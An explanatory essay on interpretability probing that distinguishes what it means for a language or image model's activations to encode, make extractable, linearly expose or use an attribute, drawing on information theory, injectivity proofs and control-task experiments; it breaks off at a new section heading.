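# Encoded, explicitly encoded and extractable: what it means for a model's representation to contain an attribute

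## What does it mean to look for an attribute inside a model?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as the next word or a label, through many arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers that control those steps, and nobody writes down what the intermediate results stand for. Probing is one way to find out. A researcher picks a property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, and trains a second, much smaller model to predict it from the network's intermediate results. If the small model succeeds, the researcher often concludes that the network "represents" or "encodes" the property.

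Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the two verbs mean, and researchers use them for claims of very different strength. This matters in practice because Google DeepMind has deployed probes on its Gemini models to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports work behind those probes.

### Layers, activations and attributes

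A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. The numbers a layer outputs for a given input are its activations, and the ordered list of them is an activation vector. A list of d numbers gives the coordinates of a point in a space of d dimensions, so every input corresponds to a point, and we can ask which inputs lie near each other or on which side of a line they fall.

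Language models first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute an activation vector for every token at every layer. In most current models a layer adds a correction to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, give the rule as

zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + fᵢ(zᵢ)

where zᵢ is the activation vector at layer i and fᵢ is the calculation that layer performs. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. They also call the activation vector at a given layer and position a representation, and the word in that use does not imply that the vector stands for anything.

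An attribute is a property of the input that someone can label, such as grammatical number, sentiment or the truth of a statement. The labels come from outside the network, from a person, a dictionary or a rule. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, make this independence from the network part of their definition of a probe. Relying on outside labels limits probes to attributes that somebody thought to label.

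### Training a probe

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, ran the procedure on 25 language models to find out whether they carry information about inflection, the grammatical form of a word, such as plural or past tense. They took sentences from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts with grammatical labels on the words. They ran each complete sentence through a model and stored the activation vector at the target word from every layer. If the model had split the word into pieces, they used the vector of the last piece. This gives one table per layer, in which each row contains a word's activation vector and its label.

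From then on the network stays frozen. Its own weights do not change, and the probe works only on the stored table. Li and Subramani divided the rows into a training, a validation and a test set, and fitted two kinds of probe to the training rows. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b

For a yes-or-no attribute, the probe answers "yes" when the score passes a threshold. For an attribute with several values, it computes one score per value and picks the highest. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights that bring its scores as close as possible to the labels. The second kind of probe was a small neural network with 64 hidden units, which can learn curved boundaries, whereas a linear probe can learn only flat ones. Li and Subramani used the validation rows to choose settings and report accuracy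 on the test rows, which were not used to fit either probe.

The test rows matter because activation vectors are long. When a vector has more coordinates than there are training examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels on those examples, even random ones, so we need to test it on new inputs to see whether it found a pattern.

For English inflection, the linear probes scored between about 0.9 and 1.0 at nearly every depth. Such a score needs a baseline, because if nine nouns in ten are singular, a probe that always answers "singular" also scores 0.9. Li and Subramani therefore also trained probes on arbitrary labels, a check known as a control task, which changed the interpretation of one result. Probes recovered a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") from early layers with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0, but they recovered the arbitrary labels almost as well. For inflection,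 accuracy was clearly higher on the real labels than on the arbitrary ones. Even there, they caution that the method detects correlations in the activations, not a causal mechanism.

Neuroscientists trained models of this kind first. Ivanova and colleagues trace the practice to studies from the early 2000s that decoded what people were seeing from recordings of their brain activity. In language processing, Köhn and a group led by Gupta trained classifiers on word vectors in 2015. The linear probe got its name in 2016, when Alain and Bengio, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier to each layer of several image networks without altering the networks. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. In 2022, Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* reviewed the results and doubts that had accumulated since. Belinkov defines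 a probing result as a score that depends on the network, the data that trained it, the probe and the probe's own dataset, and questions how to interpret a score of 87.8 with nothing to compare it to.

### The photograph

A colour photograph of a cat, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Those numbers are enough to determine whether the picture shows a cat, because a trained image network receives nothing else and gives the right answer. Few people would say that the pixel array represents "cat", though it would if containing the information were enough for representation. A camera that cannot recognise anything stores the same array. Moving the cat slightly to the left changes a great many of the numbers but not the label.

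Brain scientists call the same puzzle "decoding from the retina". An analyst with a strong enough method could identify objects from the retina's activity, but Ivanova and colleagues point out that this would not make the retina an organ of object recognition. Alain and Bengio make the same point by printing the raw hexadecimal code of an image file next to the picture, which shows a lion. They remark that the code contains more information, but only the picture can help a viewer escape the lion.

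Processing cannot add information about the input. This is a theorem about mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. So the last layer of an image network cannot hold more information about cats than the pixels did, but the layers can change the form of that information. Alain and Bengio measured this change in ResNet-50, an image network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A linear probe at the input was wrong 99 per cent of the time, and the error fell almost steadily with depth to 31 per cent at the last block.

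Some of the improvement over raw pixels comes from giving the later probes more numbers to work with. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the whole image, which leaves one number per channel, so a probe gets three numbers at the input and 2,048 at the last block. A representation can also become easier for a probe to read without the network having learned anything. In their small network for handwritten digits, the randomly set layers cut the probe's error from 8 to 2 per cent before any training.

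We could say that the pixels in the photograph represent "cat" because they carry the information. This is consistent, but every layer that keeps the information then represents "cat" too, so saying that layer 20 does wouldn't distinguish it from those other layers. Alternatively, we could require more than carrying the information. We might require that a simple probe can read the attribute, that the attribute has its own place in the vector, that the network acts on it, or that the network can be mistaken about it. An attribute can meet some of these conditions without meeting them all.

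### Four points on a square

A smaller example allows exact answers. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, x and y, and the network writes one yes-or-no attribute, a, into x and another, b, into y. The four possible points are the corners of a square. The neuroscience paper *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* has an example of the same figure, with shape along one side and colour along the other.

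| Point (x, y) | a | b | Exactly one of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe is enough to read a. The vertical line x = ½ separates the two points with a = 1, on its right, from the two with a = 0. The corresponding probe computes the score x − ½, which is positive exactly when a = 1.

The last column is exclusive or (XOR). The point determines it completely, but no line separates its two values. Suppose one did, with a score w₁x + w₂y + c that is positive for "yes" and negative for "no". The two "yes" points require w₂ + c > 0 and w₁ + c > 0, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. The two "no" points require c < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c < 0, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0. These two results contradict each other. A line can get at most three of the four points right.

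A probe that can multiply can compute the XOR, because x + y − 2xy equals the last column at every corner. *From sensory to perceptual manifolds* describes this step geometrically. The product of the two coordinates becomes a third axis, which twists the flat square into a curved surface and makes the problem solvable. But the network in the example stored only a and b, so the probe computed the XOR itself. (Whether language models make such combinations readable by a linear probe is a separate, empirical question.) *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, makes the general point that success with a complex probe may show only that an attribute can be computed from a representation.

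The square also shows that a linear probe can predict one attribute perfectly while its score also depends on another. The score x ranks both points with a = 1 above both points with a = 0. So does x + ½y, whose values at the four corners, in the order of the table, are 0, ½, 1 and 1½. Both probes predict a without error, but the second score also changes with b. Klein (2026) builds on this example in *Decodability Is Not Validity* and finds the same thing in real models. Klein trained probes to predict a restaurant review's opinion of the service, using data in which the opinion of the food agreed with it nine times in ten. In Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, several probes matched the most accurate one. Edits that changed only the opinion of the food still moved their "service" scores by 54 to 83 per cent of the gap between good and bad service. With balanced training data, the average shift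 was much smaller, from 2 to 28 per cent among the most accurate probes. Only nine of the probes trained on balanced data met the strict test for equal accuracy, so the exact range deserves little weight. The effect also appeared in a second model and with other pairs of attributes.

### What "represents" can mean

The examples call for separate words. Each of the following is a different claim about an attribute and a representation.

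| Claim | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Encoded, or present | The representation carries some information about the attribute, whatever it would take to get it out. |
| Extractable | A stated family of probes, with a stated amount of training data, predicts the attribute on new inputs better than a stated baseline. |
| Linearly readable | A weighted sum of the activations plus a constant is enough to extract the attribute. |
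| Explicitly encoded | A fixed part of the representation carries the attribute and keeps its meaning when other attributes change. |
| Used | Changing the information about the attribute in the representation changes the model's output in the way the attribute would lead one to expect. |
| Represented as such | The state carries information about the attribute, the model uses it as information about that attribute, and the state can be wrong about it. |

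In the photograph, "cat" is present, and a large enough probe can extract it. In the square, a is linearly readable and also explicitly encoded, because x gives its value whatever b is, while XOR is present but not linearly readable. Neither example shows whether a model uses the attribute. Testing that requires an intervention, in which a researcher edits the activations during a run to see what changes downstream. These terms are easy to confuse with "linear representation", which means that the activations are a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each attribute. This restricts how information is stored in the activations, but not how it is read out. The square is a linear representation because each point is a times (1, 0) plus b times (0, 1).

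Published work does not keep to these distinctions. Belinkov found that early papers offered the same kind of result as evidence of quality, readability, extractability or usability, often without defining the terms. One group took a successful probe to mean that the network was "storing readable tense information". Another took a failed probe to suggest that the information was "not represented in the hidden state", although the probe may only have been too simple. A third wrote that a property is not encoded if a probe fails to find it, then added in brackets that they meant not encoded in a useful way. Careful recent work is also inconsistent. Barez and colleagues list "P is encoded" as a conclusion that probing can support, meaning that the information is present, but elsewhere they use "encoded in" more strictly, contrasting it with "computable from". The meaning of "explicitly encoded"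 varies too, and some authors use it to mean only linearly readable. "Encoding" can also refer to a direction of prediction. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), as in neuroscience, a decoding probe predicts the attribute from the activations and an encoding probe predicts the activations from the attribute.

Bhardwaj and colleagues state that claims of representation vary in strength. They define three grades and test all three on a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The attribute was task progress, the share of the task still to be done. A linear probe on the first layer predicted it with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect, and so passed the weakest grade. The second grade requires the same probe to stay accurate when the relevant input changes. When the researchers swapped "apple" for "pear" in the instruction and left the images alone, the probe's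 output hardly changed, apparently because it depended on the scene and not on the task. A new probe, trained on such swaps at a deeper layer, did respond to them, but its R² on ordinary inputs was only 0.33.

To test for the strongest grade, they shifted the first layer's activations along the original probe's direction to mimic a later stage of the task. Probes on the later layers showed no change, and the arm's movements did not become more like those of a later stage. These results, from five demonstrations, are evidence that the model does not use this particular direction at the first layer. It may still track its progress in some other form.

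## When is an attribute present in a representation?

An attribute is present in a representation if the representation carries any information about it. Information theory makes this definition exact. An awkward consequence is that, in exact arithmetic, almost every attribute of a text is present in almost every language model's representation of it, even before training.

### Entropy and mutual information

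Suppose half the nouns in a collection are singular and half are plural. Until we see a noun, we are as unsure of its number as of a coin toss. Entropy measures this uncertainty. If an attribute T takes each value t with probability p(t), its entropy is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where the sum runs over all the values. For the balanced attribute this gives −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit. If nine nouns in ten are singular, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because the guess "singular" is usually right.

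Seeing the activation vector R may reduce the uncertainty. H(T | R) denotes the entropy that remains on average, and mutual information is the difference:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

If half the nouns are singular and half are plural, vectors that determine every noun's grammatical number carry 1 bit of information about it. If each vector still leaves a 10 per cent chance that the noun has the other number, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the vectors carry 0.53 bits. Vectors that have the same distribution for singular and plural nouns carry no information about number. We can therefore call an attribute T present in a representation R when their mutual information, I(T; R), is above zero, and fully present when it equals the attribute's entropy, H(T).

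The square of four points shows how weak this condition is. If all four corners are equally likely, x alone carries no information about the XOR of a and b, because each value of x occurs equally often with "yes" and with "no". The same is true of y. Together, x and y carry the full bit of information about the XOR, although no linear probe can read it from them. Checking a network's activations one at a time can therefore miss an attribute that is fully present in the vector.

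The definition does not mention a probe. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) describe mutual information as an upper limit on how much information can be extracted, which only a reader who knows the true probabilities can reach.

### Why a layer cannot add information

The theorem that processing cannot add information, known as the data-processing inequality, has a short proof. Let S be the input sentence and R = f(S) a layer computed from it. Anyone who has S can compute R, so learning R as well changes nothing: H(T | S) = H(T | S, R). Extra knowledge never raises the remaining entropy on average, since a reader can always ignore it, so H(T | S, R) ≤ H(T | R). Subtracting both sides from H(T) gives

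I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

The function f can be anything, including a network with billions of weights. Those weights store what the network learned in training, and they count as part of f because they are the same for every input.

The inequality applies to a whole layer, but the vector at a single word can gain information from one layer to the next, because a step called attention copies information between positions. In "love is blind", the first vector for "love" depends on that word alone, which could be a noun or a verb. Later vectors at the same position can also reflect the rest of the sentence, which shows that "love" is a noun here.

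### The theorem about BERT

The input thus limits how much information a representation can contain about an attribute. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the representations of BERT, a language model from Google, always reach this limit. Their Theorem 1 states only that BERT's representation of a sentence cannot provide more information about a syntactic attribute than the sentence itself, but the proof shows that the two amounts are equal.

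The proof assumes that BERT is one-to-one, meaning that no two sentences produce the same vectors. BERT then has an inverse, BERT⁻¹, which turns the vectors back into the sentence, and

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first step applies the data-processing inequality to BERT. The second applies it to BERT's inverse, which requires the assumption that different sentences have different vectors. Otherwise, no function could recover every sentence from its vectors, and the chain would not end at I(T; S). Because the chain begins and ends with I(T; S), every quantity in between must equal it. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that looking for syntax in these vectors makes little sense if the aim is to find out how much is there, since we already know the answer.

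They support the assumption by noting that one could list all possible sentences, whereas vectors form a continuum, so vectors drawn at random would never coincide. This argument is suggestive but not a proof, because a network does not draw its vectors at random, and many functions give the same output for different inputs. For example, a function that counts the words in a text gives the same answer for many texts.

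### A proof for language models

Five years later, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved the assumption for another class of models, decoder-only transformers. ("Injective" means one-to-one.) In these models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Most large language models are of this kind, but BERT is not. The paper proves that, with probability one, different prompts give different final-layer vectors at the last token.

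The proof takes two prompts, s and s′, and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Every operation in the model is smooth in a strong sense called real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it near each point. The squared distance between two prompts' last-token representations is therefore a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a page has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If the prompts differ at an earlier token, for example, they set the attention to copy that token to the last position. Weights drawn at random therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same representation. There are finitely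 many prompts up to a given length, so this holds for all pairs at once.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that training has zero probability of moving the weights into the set that produces collisions after any finite number of steps of gradient descent, the standard training method. Each step stretches and bends the space of weights but doesn't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none.

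The result requires a finite vocabulary and prompt length, real-analytic activation functions, initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and step sizes between 0 and 1. One can build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting vector.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no two that were the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last.

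They then recovered prompts from activations with an algorithm called SIPIT. It starts at the first position, tries tokens from the vocabulary and keeps the one whose computed vector matches the observed vector. It repeats this at each later position, keeping the tokens already found. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V, this takes at most T × V trials, whereas testing every possible prompt would take up to Vᵀ. On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in 28 seconds on average. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens.

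SIPIT needs the vectors at every position. The theorem implies that the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that vector to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise states that injectivity guarantees a single correct answer but that computing it is difficult.

### Presence is nearly automatic

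Suppose the prompt S determines an attribute T, so that T = g(S) for some rule g. A last-token vector R that identifies the prompt then also determines T, and I(T; R) = H(T). This holds for any g, whether T is the grammatical number of the first noun, whether the prompt's letter count is divisible by seven, or the arbitrary label in a control task. In the usual control task, as Pimentel and colleagues describe it, the researcher assigns each word a fixed random label, so the word determines the label.

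The proof also holds at random initialisation. An untrained network fully contains the grammatical number of every noun in its prompt, so presence cannot be evidence that a network has learned anything. It also fully contains the truth value of a sentence such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", because the sentence determines its own truth value as long as the facts stay fixed. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from activations to output probabilities, so a model's next-token predictions would also identify the whole prompt.

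Encrypted text contains information that a reader without the key can't use. Suppose an office encrypts all its messages with one secret key. Decryption restores each message exactly, so encryption is one-to-one, and the argument about BERT applies unchanged. The encrypted text carries as much information about a message's grammar and topic as the message itself does.

How much information an encrypted message carries about the original depends on whether the key is fixed. Suppose a sender encrypts a one-bit message m by XORing it with a one-bit key k. If k is always 1, the encrypted bit is the opposite of m and carries 1 bit of information about it. If the sender tosses a coin for a new k each time, the encrypted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever m is, so on its own it carries no information about m. A trained network is like the sender with the fixed key, because its weights do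 not change from input to input. Mutual information is calculated with the fixed key or weights taken as known, so it does not measure how hard it would be to recover the message or attribute without them.

### Rounding and noise

Computers store numbers with limited precision, whereas the proof assumes real numbers with unlimited digits. Llama-3.1-8B has vectors of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, a vector has 65,536 bits, so there are at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different vectors. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so specifying one takes almost 17 bits. There are therefore more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than vectors, and some of those prompts must share a vector. However, nearly all of those prompts are nonsense, so this does not show that ordinary prompts share vectors.

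von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested this on prompts drawn from 100,000 ordinary texts. With 16-bit activations no two prompts coincided at any layer, and rounding the activations to 8 bits produced no collisions either. At 4 bits, which leaves 16 levels per number, 1,713 pairs coincided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions with 4-bit weights, but rounding the weights still leaves the activations free to take finer values.

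Some prompts produce nearly identical last vectors even without extra rounding. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, proved that if a prompt ends in a repeated token, adding one more repetition changes the last vector less and less as the prompt grows, provided that the effect of position fades with distance. When they gave Gemma 7B a string of around 50 ones and a string one digit longer, the difference between the two last vectors was near the limit of machine precision. The difference never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, so this result is consistent with the injectivity proof. On real hardware, however, the last vector may lose the exact number of ones, even though the prompt determines it.

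Mutual information computed without noise does not measure how far apart a representation's values for an attribute are. If a network represents a yes-or-no attribute as +0.01 or −0.01, and both answers are equally common, that number carries 1 bit without noise. It would still carry 1 bit if the values were a million times smaller. With random noise of standard deviation 1 added, it carries about 0.00007 bits.

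The noise in deployed models is much smaller than that. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how activations change when a server processes a different number of inputs together, which alters its rounding. In a common 16-bit format, the activations at the end of a prompt typically moved by about 1 per cent. For probes that detected spam or film-review sentiment, only 0.076 per cent of the classifications of prompts changed across batch sizes and number formats. The objection from finite precision therefore matters for very fine distinctions, such as 50 ones against 51, but matters little for the broad attributes that researchers usually probe.

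### Summaries that discard information

The theorem covers the last token's vector and extends to the full set of vectors at a layer. Other summaries can lose information. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a representation that stores a number M, equally likely to be positive or negative, as M². This keeps the size of M but loses its sign, so no probe can recover the sign. ReLU, an activation function that replaces every negative number with zero, also maps different inputs to the same output, and the proof excludes it.

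Averaging often removes information. If every word has one fixed vector, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average, so the average contains no information about who bit whom. Averages of later layers can still differ, because those vectors depend on context. The pooled pixels that Alain and Bengio's probe received at the input of ResNet-50 are the same for a photograph and its mirror image, so pooling had removed information. Part of the probe's 99 per cent error at that layer is due to this loss.

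Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze several language models and trained a second network to reconstruct the input from the last-token vector. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the second network recovered 35 per cent of the tokens in 16-token inputs and 5 per cent in 512-token inputs. Badger concludes that the vectors hold little information, but defines a good memory as one from which a feasible method can rebuild the input, and limits the computation allowed for finding that method. Badger also grants that models are almost certainly one-to-one on any finite dataset. The low scores therefore measure how much of the input can be recovered within that limit, and do not contradict the injectivity results.

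### Attributes the input leaves open

A text may contain some evidence of its author's age without determining it. If the text carries 0.2 bits of information about whether the author is over forty, a one-to-one representation of it carries exactly 0.2 bits, and further layers cannot add more. If the label is a coin toss made independently of the text, no representation of the text carries any information about it. A probe that reliably predicted such tosses on new inputs would indicate a mistake in the experiment, such as test labels leaking into the training data.

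The relevant input also depends on the position. In a decoder-only model, the vector at each token reflects only the text up to and including that token. In "The keys to the cabinet are missing", the vector at "The" contains no more information about the grammatical number of the next noun than the word "the" does, which is very little. The noun's number is fully present at the end of the sentence.

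### When a finding of absence is informative

A failed probe is usually weak evidence of absence, because a probe's score gives only a lower bound on mutual information. Let H_q(T | R) be the probe's average surprise at the correct answers, the mean of −log₂ of the probability it gave them. This is never lower than the true H(T | R), so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Pimentel and colleagues' experiments show how loose the bound can be. They trained neural-network probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, using vectors from either BERT or fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. If BERT is one-to-one, its vectors identify the word and so cannot hold less information than fastText's. Yet the BERT probe did worse in six languages. In Turkish, it left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.23 for the fastText probe. The apparent deficit came from fitting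 imperfect probes to limited data, which is why they recommend using the best-performing probe available.

How the network computes the vector gives stronger evidence of absence. If the vector depends only on earlier tokens, or on averages that are the same for both values of the attribute, the attribute is absent regardless of probe results. If a singular and a plural noun produce identical vectors, number is not fully present, though it may be partly present. To show that number is wholly absent, we would need to show that the vectors of singular and plural nouns have the same distribution.

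When the only evidence is a failed probe, Su and Zhang list three possible explanations: the signal may be missing from the representation, the probe may not be powerful enough to read it, or there may be too few examples to detect it. They recommend first checking that the input contains the signal and that the labels are reliable, then calculating the smallest effect the experiment could have detected. They probed an image network's features for how fast a drone in a video was approaching or receding, and the highest correlation on held-out data was 0.08. With their sample, the experiment could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, so the result did not rule out a wide range of weaker signals. They confirmed this limit by planting artificial signals of known strength. The probe detected signals aligned with the directions it could read and missed those at right angles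 to them, so even a large enough sample would have ruled out the attribute only in the directions the probe could read.

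## What does it mean for an attribute to be extractable?

A probe may fail only because it is too weak, but a strong probe may succeed by computing the attribute itself. A language model's activations identify the whole prompt, so a probe with enough capacity and enough labelled examples can learn any attribute that the prompt determines. In the extreme case, the probe could be another language model that reconstructs the prompt from the activations and then answers questions about it. A high score would then be evidence of the second model's abilities, with very little bearing on the first model.

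The definition of "extractable" specifies a family of probes, an amount of training data and a baseline because changing any of them can change whether an attribute counts as extractable, even when the representation stays the same.

### Control tasks

To measure how much a probe contributes, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a task that they could learn only by memorising. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model with one layer of word vectors and two further layers that take in context. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred, so if "run" drew "adjective", it counted as an adjective in every sentence. Because grammar doesn't help predict these labels, the probe has to recognise each word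 and store the word's label in its weights. It can only guess the labels of words that were not in its training data.

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a difference between two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

These are their results for ELMo's first contextual layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
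|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large hidden-layer probe added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real labels and 21.6 on the random ones. The larger probe has about a million weights and the linear one about 46,000, so it has far more room to store a table of words and labels. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy on the real task, which suggests that most of the probe's capacity was unnecessary for that task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to limit overfitting, did not reliably improve selectivity.

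The choice of probe mattered more on a harder task. Hewitt and Liang asked probes to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. For the control, they randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0 per cent on the real task and 82.4 on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored higher on both, with 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some syntactic information, and they allow for a more complex probe in such cases.

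Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but their selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Most words have the same part of speech in most of their uses, so a probe can often predict the part of speech just by identifying the word. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that its slightly higher accuracy need not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

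The right control depends on which shortcut a researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning succeed in a patching test, where a researcher copies a state into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. This preserves the link between position and label but removes any other link between state and label. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

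High selectivity on a control task rules out only the shortcut that the task imitates. A probe can be selective against random word labels and still compute the part of speech from other information in the vector, such as the identity of the neighbouring words. Selectivity is therefore weaker evidence that a representation encodes the attribute than Barez and colleagues take it to be.

### The case for the strongest probe

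Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should not limit the complexity of probes. Since a probe's score gives only a lower bound on mutual information, a better probe brings the bound closer to the true value, however complex the probe is. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. A probe can learn to predict the attribute only from information that the vectors contain, so the two possibilities are the same in information-theoretic terms.

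They also criticise the control tasks themselves. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it a single label, which removes the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting. The ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns a word's training label or, for a new word, the most common label. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise badly, although much of knowing a language is memorising its words.

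The two groups draw opposite lessons from the same mistakes. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the hidden-layer probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, whereas human annotators labelled it as singular. The linear probe made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the hidden-layer probe combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was part of a name, and so drew a distinction that ELMo itself does not draw. Pimentel and colleagues reply that stronger probes make fewer mistakes overall, so a weak probe is more likely to mislead.

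*Probing via Prompting* (2022) probes a language model by prompting it for the answer, with no separate classifier. This probe scored 74.48 per cent on a part-of-speech control task, in which each word is given a random label. That was 19.8 points below its score on the real labels. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of the probes compared, which would make it the worst probe, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels cannot be in the representation. The injectivity results support this doubt, because a vector that identifies the word also determines its random label. Control accuracy therefore reflects how easily the probe can identify the word as well as how much it can memorise.

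Pimentel and colleagues are right about which probe to use for measuring how much information a representation contains. But they acknowledge that if the representation is one-to-one, a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about the representation. They suggest studying ease of extraction instead, but don't define it. They note that counting a probe's layers would not measure ease, since a network with a single hidden layer can represent any function on a bounded range if the layer is wide enough.

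Requiring the probe to be simple is not enough either. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) compared BERT with one-hot vectors, which have one coordinate per vocabulary word, set to 1 for the word in question and 0 for all others. Under a strict limit on complexity, the one-hot vectors almost always outperformed BERT, because a very simple probe can use little more than the word's identity, which one-hot vectors provide directly. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against complexity and keeping every probe for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. One of their measures of complexity is how well the probe can fit shuffled labels on its training data. They also found that BERT's advantage over context-free word vectors was small for labelling single words, but large when the probe had to reconstruct the grammatical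 structure of whole sentences.

### What probes find in untrained networks

A network with random weights is another natural baseline, since nothing a probe extracts from it can be due to the network's training. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced its two contextual layers with an untrained network. A linear probe predicted parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy from this network's output and 96.6 per cent from ELMo's second layer. With a hidden-layer probe, the figures were 97.1 and 97.0. These accuracies give little evidence that ELMo's second layer learned anything about parts of speech. But the linear probe's selectivity was much lower on the untrained network, at 20.6 against 31.4, which suggests that the probe relied more on word identity there.

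Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ran a similar comparison on seven tasks. One was to label the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject and verb. Probes scored 80.9 per cent on ELMo's word vectors, 90.3 on the output of a layer that mixed in context using random weights, and 94.0 on the first trained layer. The trained layer therefore scored 13.1 points above the word vectors but only 3.7 above the random layer, so most of the gain from context did not require training the layer that supplied it.

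Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) suggest in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* that a probe may learn a grammatical task from a word's neighbours alone. ("Linear" here refers to the order of words in a text, not to the type of probe.) If the previous word is "the", for instance, a noun or adjective is likely to follow. They trained classifiers to identify a word's neighbours from its vector and found that the vectors of models such as BERT and ELMo contain a good deal of information about exactly which words are nearby. They conclude that a probe's success does not justify claiming that a representation contains linguistic structure. In their view, strong baselines and simple probes help to estimate how hard a task is to learn, but do not show what kind of structure the vectors hold.

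### Usable information

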